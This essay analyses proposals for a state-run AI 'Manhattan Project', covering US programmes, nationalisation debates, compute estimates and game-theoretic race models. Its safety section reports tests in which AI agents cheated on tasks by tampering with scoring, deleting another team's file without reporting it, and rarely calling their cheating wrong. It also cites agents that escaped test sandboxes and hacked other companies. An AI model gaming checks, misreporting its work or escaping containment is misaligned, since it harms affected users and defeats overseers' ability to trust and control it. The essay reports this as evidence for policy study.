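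Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI at the White House, explained what a DX rating would mean in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold, the chips already in American data centres, finished models, and even electrical transformers, though it would not let the government seize a company. Ball thought this priority came close to command over any part of the economy that the project needed.

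He was surprised by how little the commission said to support its recommendation. In a report of nearly 800 pages, he found no mention of AGI or the Manhattan Project outside the recommendation. He suspected that some commissioners had included the idea to see how people would react.

Some of Ball's doubts are now out of date. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint and wondered whether anyone would need a $100 billion data centre. Since then, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by more than 30 points, and companies have kept building data centres. His questions about organisation are still good. He asked who would lead the project, who would choose between the companies' technical approaches, whether foreign researchers could stay, and whether the public would ever get to use the result. He also doubted that the United States would win a centralised race, since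 China can build power stations faster and could gather its chips in one place.

A later proposal, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), supplied some of the missing argument. It focuses mainly on espionage and describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies in them. If so, that is also a reason not to merge the laboratories hastily, because the merged project would start with every company's spies inside it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known reply to proposals of this kind, adds that rivals would probably sabotage the project.

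### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Department of Energy to build a secure computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, companies' cloud services, the government's scientific data and AI models trained for particular sciences. Researchers are to use it to work on national challenges such as fusion energy, critical minerals and semiconductors. Officials also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo programme, McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*.

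The first grants were far smaller than that. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 awards in July 2026. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. All but one were first-phase grants of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, according to *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal Science. Teams that do well can apply for a second phase worth $6 million to $15 million. More than 5,000 teams applied, and fewer than 5.6% succeeded.

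In a $60 million project called Prometheus, five national laboratories, four universities and more than 20 companies want to use AI to design, build and run nuclear reactors. They hope to halve the time a new reactor design takes, which is usually about 15 years. In October the Department of Energy made 12 second-phase awards, worth $159 million in total. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes work on simulating a fusion device by computer, mapping underground heat, designing enzymes and studying the physics of fundamental particles.

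Companies have pledged more than the department has awarded. In October, 11 of them promised $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. But the pledges consist of AI tools and compute credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Such services usually cost a company less to provide than their stated value.

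The government's largest promise is also hard to value. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion to expand the mission to over 15 agencies, but 王 points out that it did not say where the money would come from or when the agencies would spend it. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the day the first awards came out, the president's senior science adviser said federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027. Some of the $5 billion may therefore be existing research money that has been relabeled. Jaki Noronha-Hostler, a researcher at the University of Illinois, asked whether the first grants would come at the expense of theorists and teams that build experiments.

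The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science, and none of its announced projects aims to build AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contribute tools to it but still compete with one another, and each has its own weights, staff and data centres. The mission is also small compared with the Manhattan Project. The $5 billion and the companies' pledges total $7.4 billion, which would be about 0.02% of American GDP if it were all spent in one year. The Manhattan Project reached 0.4% at its peak.

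The official comparison has some basis, though. The order requires the department to write standard agreements for sharing models and data, vet outside users and follow the rules on classified information. The department also already owns the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons. A president who wanted a pooled AGI project could build on this. But the president would still have to get rival companies to hand over their best models and researchers, which nobody has tried to do.

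### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Five days earlier he had signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The name therefore does not by itself indicate a project to build superintelligence. The Genesis Mission's October awards, including those for work on enzymes, are also officially for "Super Intelligence".

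The force is a task force with 120 days to report, which gives it until around the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Unlike a typical secret weapons programme, it will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

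The government's other recent step also leaves AI development to private companies. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Members of Congress have proposed bills that would regulate AI developers but leave them private. The task force could still recommend a state project.

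A government could also have started one in secret, as the United States did in 1942, but a project on the scale of the original would be hard to hide. It would need millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as several power stations produce. Well-known researchers would leave their companies and stop publishing; a similar silence alerted Soviet physicists during the war. China would find secrecy especially difficult because it has so little compute to spare. It would have to take chips from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose new models would probably become rarer or worse, but so far these companies have kept releasing them. A small secret project that used existing models would be much harder to detect.

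### Should the state own the companies?

In 2026 American politicians argued more about who should own AI companies than about a crash programme. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and put the shares in a fund that would distribute the profits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked to meet him. Altman liked the idea of public ownership but could not support 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). President Trump told reporters that week that a public stake would be almost "a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

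In July, Altman was suggesting that the government take a 5% stake in each of the leading AI companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) had described Anthropic as not participating.

A government that owned 5% of each leading AI company would get a share of the profits but could not tell the companies what to build, so they would still compete. Under Sanders's plan it would own half of every leading developer, which might let it make them cooperate or merge. He proposed the plan as a way to share wealth and does not seem to intend a merger, but it might also be the simplest legal route to the one Aschenbrenner predicted.

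In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take over the companies, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. Much of his evidence comes from the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Ackerman adds that outsiders cannot know whether such warnings are sincere or meant to drive up share prices.

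Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms acceptable. His broader complaint is stronger, because it is strange to leave a technology to people who say it might kill everyone. But that is a reason to take the decision away from them, which a government could do by banning the most dangerous work, without nationalising the companies. If it nationalised them in order to beat China, it would be running the same risk with public money.

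Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both state ownership and central control of AI. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications, has brought calls for far-reaching political control, always for much the same reasons, including safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth. This record is a good reason to be suspicious of the latest call, since few people now wish the government had kept computers for itself.

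It doesn't settle the question, because governments did keep nuclear weapons for themselves. Aschenbrenner notes that American companies make parts for these weapons but aren't allowed to possess a finished one. Thierer's argument works if AI is more like the computer, while Ackerman's and Aschenbrenner's arguments work if it is more like the bomb. In 2024, Ball raised a version of this question with the commission when he asked how sensible a Manhattan Project for electricity would sound.

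### How large could a project be?

In July 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimated how large a model such a project could train. It assumed that the American government would start the project, pool private companies' compute, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. That would be $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's 0.4%, or $244 billion at Apollo's 0.8%.

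They began with the price of computing. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought about 22 billion operations a second. They took three years of spending at the Apollo rate, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that chips would become 30% better value each year. All the chips would then work on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their maximum speed, using a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles the number of operations. This gives

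0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model in mid-2025. Based on existing trends, Epoch had expected a training run of roughly this size in about 2030.

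The second method also showed that American companies were already on course to buy about $230 billion of hardware a year, nearly as much as the Apollo-sized budget. So most of the acceleration came from pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway.

Berg and Ho thought the project could find enough electricity. They estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power companies planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government has legal powers to have its own orders filled first.

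The 7.4-gigawatt estimate is probably too low. It seems to assume that chips running at 40% of their maximum speed use only 40% of their maximum power, but chips in a training run draw most of their maximum power even while they wait for data. Without that reduction, the estimate would be about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity. Spreading the work over several sites would make the power easier to deliver but would not reduce the total.

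They acknowledge other obstacles. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it would also cut off most of the chips. Developers usually prepare for a very large training run with a series of smaller ones, and extra money does little to shorten those.

### What would a state project add now?

Companies now spend a larger share of GDP on AI than either historical project received. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, mostly on data centres. That is about 2% of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion), or five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The table applies Berg and Ho's formula to one year's funding, assuming that chips provide 30% more computing power per dollar than in 2025.

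| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Largest training run it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | $128 billion | 2 × 10²⁸ operations |
| Apollo's peak share of GDP | $256 billion | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Four companies' planned spending | $650 billion | 10 × 10²⁸ |
| Four companies plus the Manhattan Project's share | $778 billion | 12 × 10²⁸ |

One year of the four companies' spending could buy a training run almost as large as the one Berg and Ho expected from three years of an Apollo-sized programme. This comparison overstates what the companies could do, since some of their money goes on ordinary cloud services, land and buildings, and data centres abroad. But even half of their spending would be more than the Apollo share.

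If a government spent the same share of GDP on AI as the Manhattan Project did, it would raise the total by only about a fifth. In practice, the increase would be smaller, because the factories that make advanced chips are already busy and some of the new money would just push up prices. A DX rating would give the government's chip orders priority but would not increase the supply of chips.

Merging the developers would make a bigger difference. Berg and Ho estimated that a merger without any new money would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. When they wrote, the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so a merger was equivalent to roughly a year of growth. Capacity has lately grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company would need 18 to 21 months to reach the same scale by itself, so a merger would now save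 more time.

The merged project's lead in capability would be shorter than 18 to 21 months, since Chinese models are only three to seven months behind American ones despite a sevenfold gap in compute. The comparison probably understates how much compute helps a leader, which has nobody to copy, but it still suggests that four or five times the compute would add well under 18 months of progress.

The merged project could not use all its chips for training either. Berg and Ho's calculation assumes that every chip would work on one model for 100 days. In 2026 that would mean switching off ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for more than three months and losing the income that helps pay for the next chips. If half the chips served customers instead, the training run would be half as large, equivalent to losing about nine months of growth at the current rate.

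Pooling would bring together researchers as well as chips. The researchers could stop repeating one another's failed experiments and combine each company's strengths, such as OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering. But the top models are so close in ability that the companies have probably made many of the same discoveries already. The companies also use different chips and software, and some of their staff left one company for another because they disagreed with how it was run. Combining them would probably be harder than Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, which already had the same owner. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took a year to learn to work together, they could lose more time than the extra compute saved.

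## Is one developer safer than several?

Supporters of a single project argue that having no rivals would improve safety by removing a reason to skip tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a mathematical model, and later papers have extended and disputed that model.

### A model of the race

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, and equals 1 − s.

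Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e, or enmity, is how much a team minds a rival's safe success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it dislikes a rival's safe AI as much as a disaster).

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Winning that way is worth just under s − d to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut corners to win if

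s − d > s(1 − e), which means s > d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason, which is that at this level winning no longer makes up for the extra risk the second team would have to take.

A lead of 0.2 means the follower could catch up by giving up a fifth of complete safety. With e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

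Extra teams make the race closer. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and the expected gap between the best team and the second-best of n teams is µ/(n + 1). That is a third of the range with two teams but only a sixth with five. When µ is no greater than e, averaging over all the possible gaps gives a risk of

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

When µ is greater than e, some leads are large enough for complete safety, so the true risk differs slightly. The last column of the table accounts for this.

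| Teams | Average lead | Average risk if e = 1 | Average risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% |

*Chance of disaster when every team knows every team's capability and µ = 1.*

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. This result depends on the assumption that a team can make its AI as safe as it chooses. The model leaves out a team that doesn't know how to make its AI safe, or wrongly believes it has. It can therefore show how rivalry adds to the danger, but not how dangerous a lone developer would be.

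### Does it help to know how close the race is?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They modeled a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as skipping every precaution. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the average risk is 33%, and if both know everything, it is 42%. A team that doesn't know how close the race is will probably gain nothing by dropping one precaution, because that would change the winner only if the teams were almost level. When teams know they are almost level, they can expect that dropping any one precaution could decide who wins.

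When teams know only their own capability, having more teams can be safer, which is an exception to the general rule. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

If these results held for AI, public rankings of models might be doing harm. But the 2013 model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a team's chance of beating its rival is

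1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)),

where the gap is the difference in scores and m is how decisive a small lead is. A team ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless m is high. Some teams discover that they are far apart and compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those that discover they are close.

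Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason to prefer openness. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any moment, so each can go slowly for as long as the other does. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes speeding up more tempting. Their model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies watch one another constantly and often trade the lead. It suggests that companies that want their rivals to slow down should let outsiders see their own unreleased models.

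### Is the number of developers what matters?

In several models from 2026, more developers tend to mean more danger, but a merger is not the only remedy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

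In the same model, giving firms more resources can make AGI safer when there are only a few of them, because they spend part of the extra on safety. A cautious public project could also reduce the risk, even though it would add a competitor, because private firms would respond by slowing down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which three laboratories each decide how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. Gan sets the model so that they spend half of it and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With the other settings unchanged, two laboratories would run a 53% risk, and four or five would run an 81% risk. If a common rule limited all three laboratories to the level that best served their joint interests, the risk would fall to 6%.

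The laboratories race because of what each one gains and loses by waiting. A laboratory will accept another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the strength of a month's head start (0.075), and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (0.5). With three laboratories, the threshold is 8.25%. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm it might do. The second term is the value of taking the prize from another laboratory. With one laboratory, only the discount rate remains, so the threshold is 0.25%. The threshold under the common rule is also 0.25%, so in this model three laboratories that obey a common rule are as careful as a monopoly.

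The exact figures deserve little weight. The common rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, which is close to a ban. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the rule would lower it to about 4%. Gan's results about partial measures are more useful. If only one of three laboratories slows to the common-rule level, the risk falls only from 75% to 57%, because its rivals slow down much less. If all three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they also spend more on capability, and the risk falls only to 54%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that safer technology can even increase the total risk, because competitors use it so much more boldly.

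They also argue that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. A competitor that is far behind may give up, and one that has drawn level can win without cheating. The dangerous competitor is slightly behind, capable, and hostile enough to gamble. A merger that left one strong, resentful outsider could produce this kind of competitor.

The models disagree most about whether fear of catastrophe can restrain a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it cannot. A disaster that would hit everyone equally doesn't affect a competitor's decision to race, because the competitor would suffer just as much if a rival caused it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out permanent racing, even between firms that care only about profit. Suppose two firms advancing together at full speed would increase their profits by 10% a year, and safety research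 can keep up with half that speed. Moving at half speed is then worth more to them than racing if racing carries an effective risk of more than 5% a year. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects of the other. Fear of disaster gives a firm little reason to slow down unless it thinks its rival might slow down too.

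### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, every precaution slows down the team that takes it. Some real precautions do, such as delaying a release to run more tests, but others improve the product. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of models' answers to train the models, partly to make them less harmful. People preferred the answers of one of these models, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

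Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that legal liability and coordination can keep competition from making products less safe. But these incentives are weak for a disaster that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but to neglect research into rare, catastrophic ones. It cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

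A comparison from December 2026 shows how much developers differ on a fault that customers do notice. The security company Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and recorded how often they cheated (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A model counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, a model that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

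| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*Selected results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).*

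The two models that share the lead on Epoch's index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are also among the most honest here. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety always slows development. But richer companies may be able to afford both safety and speed, and a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks might still be dangerous in other ways.

On these results, if a government had picked a single developer, the rate could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. It would also have depended on the model, since Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. With only one developer, nobody could compare its rate with others to judge whether 8% was good or bad.

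Other tests gave higher figures for the best companies. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 11% to 14% for three OpenAI models and 9% for Claude 4.7 Opus, in cybersecurity tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 475 times per model. When the institute asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its model, including alignment training, and not just on the model's capability. If so, developers can reduce cheating without making their models less capable.

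### What have developers promised to do about rivals?

The leading companies' safety policies allow for the pressure that the 2013 model describes. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

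Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

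That argument is reasonable for one company, and Gan's figures for a laboratory that slows down alone support it. But every company can use it, and if they all do, each one's safeguards can weaken to nearly the level of the least careful company's. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the offending competitor's slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. A merger has a real advantage here, because a single developer would have no domestic competitor to cite as a reason for weakening its safeguards.

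OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. The charter suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the charter expressed the fear that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

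In the 2013 model's terms, this was a promise to have no enmity (e = 0) towards a careful rival, and under that condition the leader can be completely safe. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and a company that is about to win has a strong incentive to find fault with its competitor. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a comparable bargain, in which the competitor that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, such a bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two competitors is neither too small nor too large. OpenAI and Anthropic are now so close that each could reasonably expect the other to stop.

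Company leaders have since moved towards supporting a slowdown by all developers together. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei called for slowing the frontier in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Six companies signed an accord with the White House that month, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

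### How careful was the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of whether a single project is careful, because it had no serious rival for its last year or more. It handled ordinary industrial dangers well. Between January 1943 and June 1945 it had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, a rate about 62% below that of private industry, and the National Safety Council gave it an award.

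The project also took its most extreme danger seriously. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of its physicists, suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay development for more calculations and tests, and he and others remained uneasy until after the Trinity test.

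Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in report LA-602. They calculated that air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could produce it at any temperature. They admitted that the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence unsatisfactory, and concluded that more work was "highly desirable". The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, although they had done much of the work before the test. It stayed secret until the 1970s, so nobody outside the project could check the calculation or object to the risk.

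The physicists were right, but experts working in secret can get a similar question wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about six megatons. It produced 15, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

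Secrecy also put the project's own workers at risk. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that a colleague who visited Oak Ridge found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the material was for, so they did not know the danger. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain it, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

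The two best-known accidents at Los Alamos happened after the war, when the scientists were not racing anyone. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He was working at night without another scientist, which was against the rules. He dropped a brick onto the plutonium and died 25 days later. The following May, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's accident, and moved the operators to a control room a quarter of a mile away.

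In the 2013 model, a team with no close rival takes every precaution. But people at Los Alamos had reasons besides competition to hurry or take risks. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed up than after Germany surrendered. The government wanted a test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. Slotin had done the experiment many times and grown used to it. An AI project without competitors could likewise be hurried by a president who wants a success before an election, or its researchers could grow used to worrying test results after many have come to nothing.

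### Time to be careful, or people to check

A lead helps safety only if the developer uses it to improve safety, and OpenAI's record as leader is mixed. It spent much of the delay before GPT-4's release making the model safer. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept this promise, and the company disbanded the team the next year.

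Extra time long before AGI might also be worth less than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but set out a good argument for the other side. Alignment researchers need to study very capable models, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. They may also need such models as assistants. If so, a pause long before AGI would achieve little, while a few months with an almost finished system could be very valuable. This favours a developer that can pause late, which is hard to do with a rival weeks behind.

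Several developers mean several chances of disaster. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A single project would then be safer unless the loss of competitors made it more than 4.5 times as dangerous as each of the five. If all five would fail for the same reason, such as a shared flaw in their training methods, the total risk would be 5%, and merging them would not reduce it. The real situation is probably between these two cases, since the companies use similar methods but Gray Swan found differences between them.

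Merging developers would also remove people who find mistakes. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's scaling laws in 2022, whereas Germany's wartime physicists never discovered their error about graphite. The 2013 model leaves out this kind of learning because its game ends at the first failure. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies. The incidents became public, and members of Congress demanded action. A secret project might have hidden such incidents, and no other developer would have learned to look for the same weakness.

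A single project's mistakes would also spread more widely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because so many organisations relied on the same product. If every advanced AI system came from one model, a hidden flaw in its aims would be in all of them, including any that the project used to monitor the others. A spy who got in would also find every important secret in one place.

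A single project could avoid some of these losses by paying separate teams to attack its models and by letting in outside inspectors, although the inspectors would need enough independence to halt the project. Competing companies could get much of the extra time by agreeing on a common pace, as in Gan's model, if they had a way to detect cheating. On safety grounds alone, the case for a merger is strongest when no such agreement is possible and the merged project accepts outside inspection. It is weakest for a secret project that aims to beat another country.

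Such a project could even lose the time it was supposed to gain. A merger increases the leader's distance from the next competitor, d, but may also increase enmity, e, if that competitor is a hostile foreign power. If merging the American companies raised d from 0.2 to 0.4 and e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level, d/e, would stay at 0.4.

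## How would rivals respond?

The usual reason for merging a country's AI companies into one state project is fear that a rival will build AGI first. In American debates, the rival is nearly always China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four beliefs behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's safety depends on who gains that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. A government that holds all four beliefs has good reason to think coming second would be worse than hurrying.

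Even a government that fears AI might reason this way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence, and American leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they stop, they estimate a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leaving Americans either at China's mercy or facing a machine that nobody controls. If they think these outcomes are equally bad, they should go ahead, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance.

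In this example, they would change their minds if inspections, an agreement or Beijing's lack of interest brought the 20% below 10%, because stopping would then be safer. The 10% would also probably rise if the project had to hurry.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is too dangerous. They accept two of those beliefs for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

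If American leaders can work out that superintelligence would let them disarm China, Chinese leaders can too, and they would then have a reason to attack before the project was finished. They might hack data centres or chip factories, or hit them with conventional missiles, betting that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

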